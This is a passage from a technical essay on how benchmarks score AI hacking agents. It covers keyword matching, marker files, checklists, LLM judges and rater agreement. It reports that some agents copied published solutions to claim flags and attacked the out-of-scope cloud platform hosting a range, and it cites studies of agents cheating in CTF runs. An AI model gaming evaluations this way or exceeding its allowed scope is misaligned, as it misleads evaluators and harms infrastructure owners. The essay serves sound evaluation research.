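Singer and colleagues' examples of irrelevant activity include guessing passwords for SSH (a remote login service), looking for misconfigured files and attacking services that had no exploitable flaw. Guessing passwords is a waste of time if no account has a guessable one. But a reference solution can't establish that no account does, and agents have got in with default passwords in recorded runs on MHBench.

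A successful password guess could be scored in two opposite ways. In the Equifax replica, the intended route is to find plain-text SSH passwords on a web server and use them to log in to the databases. Suppose an agent on that web server guesses a database password instead. It may well use the same login command as the reference solution, from the same host, and get much the same output. The keyword match would then credit it with the intended login. If the agent guesses the password with a special tool that the solution never uses, the relevance rule could dismiss the step that gave it access.

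A false match does limited damage because the procedure credits each task separately. An agent that guessed the password would get no credit for finding the stored one unless its output also contained the keywords for that task. A scorer that filled in the whole route would credit the agent with finding the stored password even without those keywords.

Singer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reach a state in a way that doesn't produce the expected keywords, and they reviewed the logs by hand to reduce this risk. Missing a step this way makes the agent look worse than it is. I expect the opposite error, crediting a step the agent didn't take, to be harder to catch, because reviewers have no particular reason to recheck a match.

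For example, an agent that logs in to a leftover administrator account may see the same username as one that has just raised its privileges. MHBench's path verifier confirms only that the planned route works, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

### Checking the target itself

A scorer can also ignore what the agent printed and look for an effect on the target. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark with two parts, one with 15 real web applications that have 110 listed flaws and the other with 8 cyber ranges that have 156 internal hosts.

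In the web part, the agent submits a working exploit for each flaw it finds. The verifier first checks that the exploit has the right effect. For SQL injection, in which an attacker gets an application to run database commands, the exploit must retrieve a random string the evaluators planted in the database. The verifier then compares the web address the exploit attacks with the one in the reference exploit.

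The second check is needed because the effect alone can't distinguish two flaws of the same type. If a shop's login page and search page both allow SQL injection, the planted string could have come through either. Liu and colleagues point out that CVE-Bench, an earlier benchmark, checks only the outcome, which doesn't show which page the agent used. Their address check supplies edge evidence. They criticise outcome-only scorers for not observing the address and the input parameter, but their own check compares only the address, so it can't distinguish two SQL injection flaws in different fields of the same page.

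The benchmark also has a sensible rule against counting one flaw several times. An agent that can run code on a server can usually read and delete files there too, so the instructions require it to report only the code execution.

The cyber ranges use a much simpler rule. The agent writes a marker file on each host it compromises, and if the task includes raising privileges, the file must go in a directory that only root can write to. The verifier checks these directories periodically and counts a host as compromised once the file appears. A marker in the root-only directory is good evidence that the agent had root access, but the file would be the same whether the agent used an exploit, a factory password or a leftover account.

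This doesn't make the benchmark's score wrong, because it counts compromises, not techniques. But Liu and colleagues list the techniques that each range covers, such as privilege escalation and credential reuse, and a reader could easily mistake a compromised host for proof that the agent used the technique listed for it.

The design handles some of the four sources of error better than others. Each trial gets its own copy of the target, and the software cleans up afterwards, which should prevent one run from helping the next. Weak passwords account for 6 of the 110 web flaws, and one range's intended attack starts with a weak password, so the reference already includes some passwords that would be unmodelled edges elsewhere. Other processes are more of a problem, because some ranges run antivirus software or a simulated defender. If either deleted a marker between two of the verifier's visits,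 the verifier would miss a real compromise.

Liu and colleagues say that their verifiers may undercount partial progress and alternative valid attack paths. When an agent reports a real web flaw that is not in the reference set, researchers have to confirm it by hand, and they leave it out of the main score. In one of the more impressive results in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found such a flaw, previously unknown, in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows. The flaw let an attacker write files outside the intended folder.

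### Accepting other routes

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) treat alternatives more generously in *Big Enough to Break Out*. They compared two versions of PentestGPT, a system that uses language models for penetration testing. In the older version, a person typed in the commands that Kimi K2.5 proposed. The newer version ran on its own with Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers wrote checklists of 14 subtasks for two practice machines, Bob and Tr0ll, from at least two independent walkthroughs before reading any transcripts. A subtask earned credit only if the transcript contained command output or other direct evidence that the agent had completed it, beyond the agent's own claim. They also accepted valid alternative routes.

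These rules conflict when an agent takes an alternative route that skips some of the subtasks. There is no direct evidence for the skipped subtasks, but withholding credit for them penalises the agent for taking another route. Lovelace and colleagues resolve this, at least for the newer system, by giving every solved run 14 out of 14 "by definition".

This matters because the routes differed. On Bob, all six runs of the newer system got in through the same web shell, a page on the server that runs whatever commands a visitor sends. One run then reached root in a single exploit task. Another tried one way of raising its privileges, which failed, and then reached root by logging in with a password it had recovered. All six runs scored 14 out of 14.

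The newer system solved both machines in all twelve of its admitted runs, so it received all 168 possible credits. The older system solved neither machine, and its three runs earned 7, 9 and 7 credits from a reading of the transcripts, or 55 per cent of the possible total. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects different scoring rules as well as different ability. The newer system clearly did better, but a strict count of its subtasks might put it below 100 per cent.

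Giving full marks for a solved machine is a reasonable way to measure how far an agent got, but not to measure coverage, which is supposed to show which edges the agent took.

Lovelace and colleagues also exclude runs in which the target malfunctioned, for example because a service failed to start, a network route was broken or the virtual machine was misconfigured. This is good practice, but it probably catches faults that block an agent more often than faults that help one, because a blocked run visibly stops while a run that benefits from a fault looks like a success. The router fault in Zero Energy helped the agent. Lovelace and colleagues add that their scoring needed human judgement and that independent scoring would strengthen future evaluations.

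### Matching reports to a list of flaws

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) scores findings, the vulnerabilities that an agent reports at the end of its work, rather than steps. Experts first list the known flaws in each target. A language model then compares every finding with every entry on the list and marks all the plausible matches, so one finding can match several entries. Finally, an algorithm pairs findings with matching entries, using each finding and each entry at most once and making as many pairs as possible. An unpaired finding counts as a duplicate if it had a plausible match and as a false positive if it had none.

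The pairing stops an agent from getting credit twice for the same entry, but it can also resolve a vague report in the agent's favor. Suppose the list has one SQL injection flaw in the login page and another in the search page. An agent finds only the first and reports it twice, once precisely and once as "SQL injection in the application". The precise report matches the login entry, and the vague one plausibly matches both. The algorithm makes as many pairs as possible, so it pairs the vague report with the search entry, and the agent gets credit for both flaws after finding only one.

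Writing entries more carefully reduces this problem only up to a point. Conde and colleagues warn that if an entry is too general, a scorer can't tell whether a finding refers to that flaw or to another of the same type. If it is too specific, the scorer may reject an agent that found the same flaw by a different path. Instructors face a similar choice when they decide how detailed to make a reference graph.

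The researchers tested the matching on 50 findings that security experts had already classified, 25 genuine and 25 false positives. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the judge, the system misclassified only about one finding on average, calling a genuine finding a duplicate. However, the 25 genuine findings all belonged to different entries on the list, so the test shows little about how the system handles repeated reports of one flaw, where the pairing is most likely to go wrong.

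The language model that does the matching receives only the two written descriptions, including the agent's steps for reproducing the flaw. It doesn't receive the log or test the target, so an agent that got in with a default password could earn credit for a listed flaw by describing it convincingly. That may be acceptable in a test of whether agents can find flaws, but the score isn't evidence that the agent used the flaw to get in.

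Real flaws that are missing from the list count as false positives until an expert reviews them. Conde and colleagues recommend reviewing unmatched findings periodically, updating the list and then scoring the runs again automatically. This is necessary because even a simple exercise can contain flaws its builders did not intend, which Conde and colleagues illustrate with a target called xben-090. It comes from a benchmark that measures success only by whether the agent obtains a secret string, but the experts' list for the target has 20 vulnerabilities. A scorer that checks only for the string would miss the unintended flaws.

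The table below applies the four sources of error to each procedure. The last column, based on the rules alone, describes what could go wrong if someone used the score as evidence of how the agent got its access.

| Scorer | What it observes | What it infers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreolini and colleagues | Commands, network events and processes | That all unmatched events at the last error node belong to the new route | All four with a coarse graph; mainly residual state and concurrent processes with a fine one |
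| Singer and colleagues | Output of the agent's commands | That matching keywords mean a completed task | All four, if the output looks the same |
| Liu and colleagues, web part | The exploit's effect and the address it attacks | That the same address and effect mean the same flaw | A misconfiguration that adds a similar flaw at the same address |
| Liu and colleagues, ranges | A marker file on the host | That the agent compromised the host | Unintended default passwords, misconfiguration and concurrent processes |
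| Lovelace and colleagues | Transcripts, and the outcome of solved runs | All 14 subtasks, if the newer system solved the machine | All four, although they exclude runs with known target faults |
| Conde and colleagues | The agent's written findings | That similar descriptions mean the same flaw | Unintended default passwords, misconfiguration and concurrent processes; each run starts from a clean installation |

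## Experiments on how consistently judges label agent logs

Judges can label the same log differently even when the scoring procedure seems clear. Researchers measure this by giving the same logs to several judges and comparing their labels. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on hacking logs, for a benchmark called DeepRed.

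DeepRed has ten capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which an agent breaks into a machine to find a secret string, the flag. It turns a public write-up of each solution into a sequence of checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, getting a first shell (command-line access) on the target and becoming root. A rater marks each checkpoint as reached or not, and the run's score is the number reached. The checkpoints describe outcomes, so the score doesn't depend on which tool the agent used.

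The human baseline used 60 logs from three models, each of which attempted every challenge twice. Two of four raters labelled each log independently, without knowing which model had produced it. The first logs took several hours each to label while the raters got to know the challenges, and later ones took less than an hour. Agreement between raters was 0.819 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.78 by mean pairwise Cohen's kappa.

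### What kappa and alpha measure

Two raters who both reject most checkpoints will agree often even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the usual formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of labels on which the two raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

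Suppose two raters label 200 checkpoints and each marks 40 as reached. Chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68. If they agree on 186 checkpoints (93 per cent), kappa is (0.93 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.78, the same as in DeepRed. With 14 disagreements, each rater rejects 7 of the 40 checkpoints the other marks as reached. A kappa of 0.78 can therefore leave about one in six of a rater's credited checkpoints in dispute. The share of 40 in 200 is invented but realistic, since the ten models in DeepRed's main evaluation completed between 5 and 35 per cent of checkpoints on average.

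Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It pools the labels of all the raters, even when each has labelled only some of the logs. The mean pairwise kappa averages the kappas calculated separately for each pair of raters. Four raters make six pairs, so if the logs were spread evenly among the pairs, each pair had only ten logs in common.

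Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is common. In *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour, human annotators passed 16.7 per cent of responses. A judge that failed every response would have matched them in 83.3 per cent of comparisons. A panel of model judges matched them in 81.0 per cent, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40, compared with 0.31 between the two annotators.

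Kappa can be misleading when a label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators in one category but −0.01 in another where violations were rare, because a few disagreements outweighed the agreement on clear cases. Shortcuts in a cyber range may also be rare, so a study of how well judges spot them should report the counts as well as kappa.

### Summarising the log before judging it

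People are too slow to label every run, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues automated the work in two stages. One language model condenses the log into a step-by-step summary, and a second compares the summary with the checkpoints. They tried three summarisers with four judges and calculated the mean kappa between each pairing and the human raters:

| Summariser | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Grok 4.1 Fast | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Judged by GPT 4.1 Nano |
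|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.31 | −0.11 |

The best pairing of summariser and judge scored 0.72, close to the agreement between people. Every pairing that used Grok 4.1 Fast as the summariser scored below zero, although it was one of the best judges when it read Gemini's summaries. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that weak summaries can erase or distort technical evidence before the judge sees it.

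Erasure alone probably doesn't explain the negative values. A judge with no evidence might guess or reject every checkpoint, and either would give a kappa of about zero. To reach −0.33, a judge has to credit checkpoints people rejected and reject ones people credited. Either the summaries reversed what had happened, or the pipeline had a fault.

Even an accurate summary can omit the detail that distinguishes one edge from another. For example, "Logged in to the database with valid credentials" leaves out the account name and source host, so it fits a factory password, a stored password and an account left by an earlier run equally well. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), which matches recorded commands to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, notes that many techniques are ambiguous in isolation. The surrounding commands help to tell them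 apart, but summarisers tend to cut those commands.

The loss compounds if a model reads a long log in batches and carries a summary from each batch to the next. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, model this as a constant rate of loss. If each summary keeps 85 per cent of the facts it receives, only about half of the first batch's detail is left by the fifth batch. This figure is calculated rather than measured. The loss still matters because an evaluator would look at the start of the log for signs that an account or session already existed. Noumi and colleagues recommend storing any fact the model must keep and rereading it word for word.

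DeepRed's summaries also include the reflections that the agent writes every five steps. Al-Kaswan and colleagues keep them because they help to explain what the agent was trying to do, but they can also preserve the agent's mistakes. For example, an agent that found an open session but believes its exploit worked will probably write that the exploit worked.

### Judges that search the full log

*PentestJudge* (August 2025), an earlier system, gives its judge tools for searching the raw log instead of a summary, and the judge can save notes as it goes. The agent's task was to become administrator of a Windows domain in a practice network of five machines. Experienced penetration testers divided this task into a tree of smaller requirements ending in yes-or-no statements, and a separate instance of the judge decides each statement. Some statements describe only a state, such as having system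 privileges on a certain host. Others specify a start and an end, such as moving from a named account to a named server, which makes them closer to describing an edge in an attack graph.

The researchers compared 13 models with human experts on three runs, and each model graded every run five times. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the judge finds). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.83 and an accuracy of 85 per cent. A judge that answered at random had an F1 of 0.49.

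The overall score hid large differences between types of requirement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on whether the agent had met its attack objectives but only 0.50 on operational security, which includes staying unnoticed. GPT-4.1 scored 0.78 on objectives and 0.88 on operational security. The scores on objectives are the most relevant to attack graphs, but all three runs came from one agent in one network.

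Some of the errors would matter a lot for attribution. One requirement prohibited breaking in by trying one password after another, and some judges failed an agent for cracking password hashes, which means working out passwords offline from their scrambled form. The two methods are different edges in an attack graph, though both can lead to the same login. More specific wording fixed this error.

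Judges also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One account was off limits to the agent, and several open-weight models passed the agent after finding no sign of the account in a handful of tool calls, leaving more than a hundred unread. A scorer has the same problem when it needs to rule out a default password or a leftover session as the agent's route.

Newer models still miss evidence in long logs. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to look for cheating in CTF runs. They read several hundred logs themselves and found that the judge had missed evidence deep in logs of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searches every log for suspicious patterns, then had the judge reconsider any case where it and the program disagreed. A person settled the remaining cases.

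### Judging how the agent got the flag

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring misattribution, because its judges label the route as well as the result. The study covers 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 CTF challenges. Software finds where the flag first appears in the log, and a language model decides whether the agent had genuinely exploited the target by then. If so, the solve is labeled "genuine". If the flag came from the target without a visible exploit, it is labeled "undemonstrated".

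Security researchers then rejudged 92 of the solves without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5 per cent of the genuine labels and 86.7 per cent of the undemonstrated ones. Milner and colleagues report no kappa for this check, but the percentages fit a sample of either 77 genuine and 15 undemonstrated solves or 62 and 30. If every disagreement was between these two labels, kappa would be about 0.74 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Both values are similar to the agreement between DeepRed's human raters, but the question in this check is much closer to attribution.

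However, the rule for a genuine solve requires only that an exploit succeed before the agent finds the flag, not that the exploit lead to the flag. An agent could run a working exploit, then find the flag in a file that was readable all along, and the run would still count as a genuine solve. The human reviewers would probably catch an obvious case, but a less obvious one could fool both them and the model.

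Milner and colleagues also tried simpler methods, with poor results. One looked for keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It marked 28.2 per cent of the solves backed by an exploit as suspicious and 29.0 per cent of the unsupported ones, so it hardly distinguished them. This is a reason to be cautious about keyword scoring in general, although Singer and colleagues matched the output of commands rather than the commands themselves. Statistics about the whole run, such as the mix of tools, did little better. The best had an AUC of 0.617, so it would rank a random pair of runs correctly about 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The routes differ mostly in the sequence of actions and responses.

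Judges can do very well when they have evidence from outside the log. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents write inputs that should crash a program through one particular flaw, and the graders also have a version with the flaw repaired. A simple rule that credits any input that crashes the original but runs cleanly on the repaired version wrongly credited two crashes unrelated to the intended flaw. A language-model judge rejected both, and it achieved 99.1 per cent precision and 97.2 per cent recall against labels that the researchers settled by hand. The researchers settled those labels in the same review that corrected the judge's mistakes, so these figures may slightly overstate its accuracy.

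### Attempts that a scorer cannot evaluate

Judges sometimes can't label an attempt because the log is cut off, an error interrupts the scoring or a provider blocks the content. Many evaluation tools record these unlabelled attempts as failures. Noumi and colleagues analyse the resulting bias for AI red-teaming, where testers try to make a model break its own rules, but the arithmetic applies to any scorer.

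The likelihood ratio is the chance that the scorer reports success when the attempt succeeded, divided by the chance that it reports success when the attempt failed. The higher the ratio, the more strongly a positive label indicates that the attempt succeeded. If the scorer records every unscoreable attempt as a failure, the observed ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the share of real successes the scorer could evaluate and divided by the share of real failures it could evaluate.

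Suppose the scorer reports success for 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of real failures, a ratio of 3. If it can't evaluate 20 per cent of the successes and 5 per cent of the failures, the observed ratio falls to 3 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 2.5. Noumi and colleagues expect successes to be unscoreable more often than failures, because a response that breaks the rules is more likely to trigger a block. The scorer then misses the most serious cases, and the model looks safer than it is.

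Something similar is likely in a cyber range, because a run that gets further usually has a longer log, which is more likely to exceed the judge's limits. Even if successes and failures are equally likely to be unscoreable, which leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, the scorer still counts too few successes.

Noumi and colleagues recommend a separate "unscoreable" label. Suppose an agent attempts e2 100 times and the scorer credits 40 attempts, rejects 50 and can't evaluate 10. Counting the 10 as failures gives a success rate of 40 per cent, and leaving them out gives 44 per cent. If the other labels are right, the true rate is between 40 and 50 per cent, and reporting this range is better than choosing one number.

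### Agreement on the wrong cause

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. If an agent logs in to a leftover root account, two careful raters will both mark the checkpoint "became root on the web server" as reached. Despite their agreement, a scorer could then credit e2, which the agent never took.

Discussing a rubric can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored explanations of web attacks, and their pairwise kappas rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.93–0.97 after calibration. According to the paper, this convergence is not the same as independent reliability. When another expert rescored a second set of explanations, agreement was only 0.59 on a similar scale.

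Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. Noumi and colleagues point out that two judges from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second adds little. *PentestJudge* found that models gave much the same grades each time, and predicted little benefit from a majority vote. It also treated the human grades as the truth, partly because similarly skilled experts had not disagreed about the same run. The lack of disagreement suggests the rubric is clear, but experts with the same training could miss the same errors.

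Agreement is often lower when judges have to name a responsible step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts looked for the causes of failures in multi-agent systems. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. The gap was far larger in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), where GPT-4o judged one set of failed runs and named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of cases but the right step in only 6.9 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model and these were not hacking logs, but the results show that a judge can get the broad outcome right and still not find the step.

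DeepRed's raters didn't face this harder task, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues treated each challenge as having a single solution path and saw no alternative paths when they labelled the logs. They acknowledge that a write-up may describe only one of several solutions, in which case the rubric should have a separate sequence of checkpoints for each. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) observes that CTF challenges usually have a single attack path by design. DeepRed also restores its machines between runs, so the raters were unlikely to see an account left over from an earlier run. The agreement of 0.78 is therefore good evidence that people can tell how far an agent got along a known route, but it doesn't show whether they could tell two routes apart.

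The agents were also weak by current standards. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35 per cent of the checkpoints, and no agent obtained a root flag in preliminary tests. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had excluded expensive models. Milner and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on different challenges, and these models recovered the flag in about 76 per cent of the attempts that could be evaluated. DeepRed's agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, so its raters saw few of the late steps where a stronger agent would have more routes to choose from.

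## Recorded runs that used routes missing from the graph

DeepRed treats each challenge as having a single solution. Larger networks offer more ways in, and agents sometimes take one that the evaluators hadn't planned. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, describe several such runs. They mainly wanted to know whether AI defenders make a range harder for AI attackers, but they first let the attackers work unopposed. They used three kinds of range:

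| Range | Networks | Measure of success | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO Labs, from the training company Hack The Box | Dante (15 machines) and P.O.O. (2 machines) | 27 and 5 flags | About 8 hours |
| MHBench | Eight networks of 2 to 30 hosts | 164 flags | 60 minutes |
| CYBER RANGES, from a supplier of military and government exercises | An enterprise network (about 20 hosts) and a military intelligence scenario (about 15) | Hosts on which the agent gained full control | No limit |

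Claude Opus 4.6 carried out most of the attacks. The researchers also tried Opus 4.5 and alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own machines. The agent received an entry point but no map of the network. In some runs it worked alone, and in others it created helpers that worked separately or shared a communication channel. If the agent paused for instructions, a person told it to continue but gave no advice.

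All three measures count flags or hosts, not edges. On MHBench, the flags are in root's private folder on each host, so a captured flag shows that the agent had root access but not how it gained that access. The same is true of Liu and colleagues' marker files.

### A default password on MHBench

Enterprise A, one of the MHBench networks, has ten web servers, ten employee machines and ten databases. Opus 4.6 captured 20 of the network's 30 flags with no defender present. It first exploited a known flaw in Apache Struts, a web application framework, to run commands on all ten web servers from an ordinary service account.

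The agent then tried two well-known privilege escalation exploits, but both failed because the machines were patched. Next it guessed passwords, and a default password worked. The service account had full administrator rights for anyone who knew its password, so the agent became root. It used login keys stored on the web servers to get into all ten employee machines, where the same password gave it root again. It never found the service that leads to the databases, so it missed the last ten flags.

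The log shows an agent running privilege exploits and, soon afterwards, working as root. A judge that checks only for an attempted exploit and later root access would wrongly credit the exploit. The judge has to read the output in between, where the exploits fail and the password works, to identify the correct edge.

It is harder to establish whether the password was an intended route. In the program-generated MHBench networks, Singer and colleagues assign a privilege flaw to every edge that raises privileges, such as a vulnerable version of the tool that lets ordinary users run commands as root.

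Enterprise A is one of the paper's ten hand-designed networks. An earlier version of the paper describes the route through it. The web servers run a vulnerable version of Struts, and each holds credentials for a random employee machine. One management database has a badly configured network service and gives access to the other nine. The description mentions neither a privilege step nor a default password. The same version of the paper lists privilege flaws for other networks, including Enterprise B, so the omission was probably deliberate.

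The goal was also different. Singer and colleagues ask the attacker to copy data from the ten databases, and nothing in their description requires root access. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count flags that normally only root can read, which adds a privilege step on every host that the documented design has no edge for. By Singer and colleagues' measure, the run would have scored zero, because all 20 flags came from web servers and employee machines.

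The same password also worked in EquifaxSmall, a six-host MHBench network. In runs with a defender on one web server, it gave the agent root on all four databases. The password works on three kinds of host across two networks, so it seems more likely to come from a shared machine image or set-up script than to be a weakness chosen for particular edges.

*Perry* (2025), which shares some authors with the work that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite as the source of MHBench, shows how this could happen. The framework defines a network by its topology, assets, host configuration and vulnerabilities. Creating a user is part of host configuration, so a script could set a weak password there without anyone listing it as a vulnerability. The framework then saves a snapshot of each host and restores it at every launch, so the password would be there in every run.

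Test attacks might not reveal it either, because the framework's own attacker raises its privileges by searching a database of exploits, not by guessing passwords. Singer and colleagues considered nine exploits enough for the ten networks in MHBench at the time.

The password was probably not an intended route, but the published descriptions are inconclusive. The benchmark's set-up code might show which script set the password but not why. *Perry* can also create decoy users with weak passwords to trap attackers, so even a deliberately weak password isn't necessarily an intended route.

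This uncertainty is the scoring problem, because an edge-level score depends on the answer. As a rough calculation, suppose the graph has one edge into each of the 30 hosts and one from an ordinary account to root on each host, for a total of 60 edges. The agent got into 20 hosts and became root on all 20.

| Meaning of a root edge | How the scorer credits it | Credited edges | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
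| Becoming root by any method | Direct evidence | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| Becoming root through a software flaw | Inferred from the flag | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| Becoming root through a software flaw | Direct evidence | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| No root edges, as in the documented design | Direct evidence | 20 of 30 | 67% |

The second row credits the agent with 20 exploits that never worked. This error is easy to miss because three of the four figures equal the flag score of 20/30. The first row is right if the builders meant the password as a route. If they meant to test privilege exploits, the third row is right and the coverage is half as large. Path optimality wouldn't reveal the difference, just as it wouldn't for the leftover root account in the six-edge example.

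Flag counts can also leave out a host that the agent had to pass through. In the EquifaxSmall runs with one defender, the agent entered through the undefended web server and went on to the databases. It captured the four database flags but neither web server's flag.

### Default passwords as a planned route

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list default credentials on network appliances and monitoring systems, along with passwords reused across services, as part of the commercial enterprise scenario's attack surface.

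Opus 4.6 used both. In its best session without a defender, it took control of 11 hosts in 4 hours and 11 minutes without exploiting any software flaw. It got into the outer firewall with credentials from a configuration file, moved to the inner firewall, and logged in to two monitoring systems that still had their factory passwords. Through these it could run commands on other machines, and it eventually extracted the credentials of all 22 accounts in the Windows domain.

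A scorer should credit the factory-password logins here because they are edges in the graph. The agent behaved much the same way on MHBench, so no rule based on behaviour alone can separate the two cases. Rejecting every default password would leave much of this attack uncredited, while accepting every one would treat an oversight by MHBench's builders as part of the test.

The evidence of intention has a weakness, however, because the scenario is not public and its attack surface is listed in the same paper as the results. Someone may have compiled that list after seeing what the agents did. A list that the builders wrote before the first run would be much better evidence.

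### Two names for the same entry step

People who agree that an agent exploited a flaw must also agree on which one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues identify the Struts flaw in the Enterprise A run as S2-045 in their text, but their diagram of the same network labels the entry step S2-048. These are different flaws of the same general type, and both let an attacker run commands on the server.

This may be a labelling mistake, or the servers may have had both flaws. The discrepancy doesn't affect the flag count, but it could change an edge-level score considerably. If a scorer builds the 30-edge version of the graph, with one edge into each host, from the diagram, and the log shows the flaw named in the text, strict scoring rejects all ten web server entries and credits only the ten logins to employee machines. Coverage falls from 20/30 to 10/30. Under a cascade rule like the one in *GARAGE*,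 it falls to zero, because every later step depends on a rejected one.

If the servers had both flaws, the graph needs ten more edges, and an agent that used only one flaw covers 20 of the 40 edges. To avoid this problem, an evaluator can define the edge as "ran commands on the web server through Struts", but then won't know which flaw the agent can exploit.

The commercial enterprise scenario has a similar inconsistency. The text describes an attack that exploited no software flaws, but a chart of techniques marks the exploitation of a public-facing application as successful in that scenario. The researchers ran two sessions without a defender, so the mark may refer to the session that the text doesn't describe. Counting techniques therefore requires a record of which session each mark came from, though counting hosts does not.

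### Flags and published solutions

A team of Opus 4.6 agents had the highest flag count on Dante, with 19 of 27. The researchers examined the run and found that the team had retrieved published solutions from the internet. They verified 14 of the flags as legitimate and invalidated the other five.

The correction lowers coverage of the flags from 70 to 52 per cent. A single Opus 4.6 agent and the version whose helpers worked separately had each captured 14 flags, and the version whose helpers worked together had appeared to capture five more. After the correction, all three designs had the same score.

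The effect on edge coverage depends on how the agents used the solutions. If they copied a flag from a web page, they took no edge and gained no access, so the scorer is wrong about the state as well as the route. If they followed the published instructions on the real machines, they did take the edges, and coverage should include them, though it would still overstate how well the agents can find routes themselves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the agents retrieved solutions instead of exploiting the machines, which fits copying better.

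Any of the 14 verified flags that the agents captured before they first opened a solution can be credited to them. A later flag might have depended on something they had read, such as a password that also worked on another machine, even if they carried out the final attack themselves.

Dante's flags also represent different amounts of access. One is in a file that websites publish for search engines, so an agent can read it without breaking into anything. Counting each flag as one compromised host would therefore overstate coverage even in an honest run.

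The Dante results show only the best run for each model and agent design. This makes inflated scores more likely to appear, because a run with five improper flags has an advantage over one with none. In this case the researchers checked the winning run. An evaluator who reports only the best runs should at least check those, since they are the most likely to contain a shortcut.

### Sixteen hosts out of fifteen

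The military scenario simulates two organisations, one of which an earlier intruder has already broken into. The researchers report that Opus 4.6 compromised 16 of 15 hosts. The 16 include machines in the adversary's infrastructure, which were not among the 15 hosts in the planned topology.

Dividing the 16 hosts by the planned 15 gives a coverage of 107 per cent, which is impossible for a share of the planned hosts. Like a path optimality above 1, it is a sign that the plan is incomplete. The correct figure depends on how many of the 16 were extra. The researchers mention extra "hosts", so there were presumably at least two, which leaves at most 14 of the planned 15, or 93 per cent. With four extra hosts, coverage would be 12/15, or 80 per cent.

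Adding two of the extra hosts to the plan changes the result: the agent compromised 16 of 17 hosts, or 94 per cent. But this total includes only the missing hosts that the agent found, and there could be others.

The error is visible only because the total exceeded 15. If the agent had compromised one fewer host, the table would have shown 15/15, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it. A scorer can avoid this error by checking host names against the plan instead of comparing totals.

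In the enterprise scenario, by contrast, the best score overstates coverage. The agent compromised 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered, or 85 per cent, but the network has about 20 hosts, so its coverage was about 55 per cent. Scoring against discovered hosts rewards less exploration, since an agent that found only five hosts and compromised them all would score 100 per cent.

Some agents left the planned network when they couldn't reach their targets. They attacked the cloud platform that ran the range and its management network, and the researchers had to rule both out of scope. MHBench's instructions also forbid reading the virtual machines' disks through the platform. An agent that did so could collect flags without taking any edge in the graph, and a flag counter would record full control of each host.

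### Faults that remove routes

Faults in a range can also remove routes. Opus 4.5 ran as a single agent on Dante ten times. In eight of the runs, it captured at most one flag before a lost network connection or a frozen tool ended the attempt. In its best run, it captured eight flags.

The average depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats the interrupted runs. The tenth run captured between zero and eight flags, since eight was the best result. Average coverage is therefore between 3 and 9 per cent over all ten runs, and between 15 and 30 per cent over the two uninterrupted runs. The published best score is 8/27, or 30 per cent.

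Counting the eight runs as failures blames the model for not completing steps it had no chance to try. The router fault in Zero Energy did the opposite by giving an agent access it hadn't earned. In the six-edge example, losing the connection would block every remaining edge at once, while the reference graph would still show them all as open.

Excluding the interrupted runs is better, but it is safe only if the agent did not contribute to the faults. Its heavy scanning could have overloaded a connection, for instance. The evaluator would need the range's own records to check whether this happened. In any case, two runs are too few for a reliable average.

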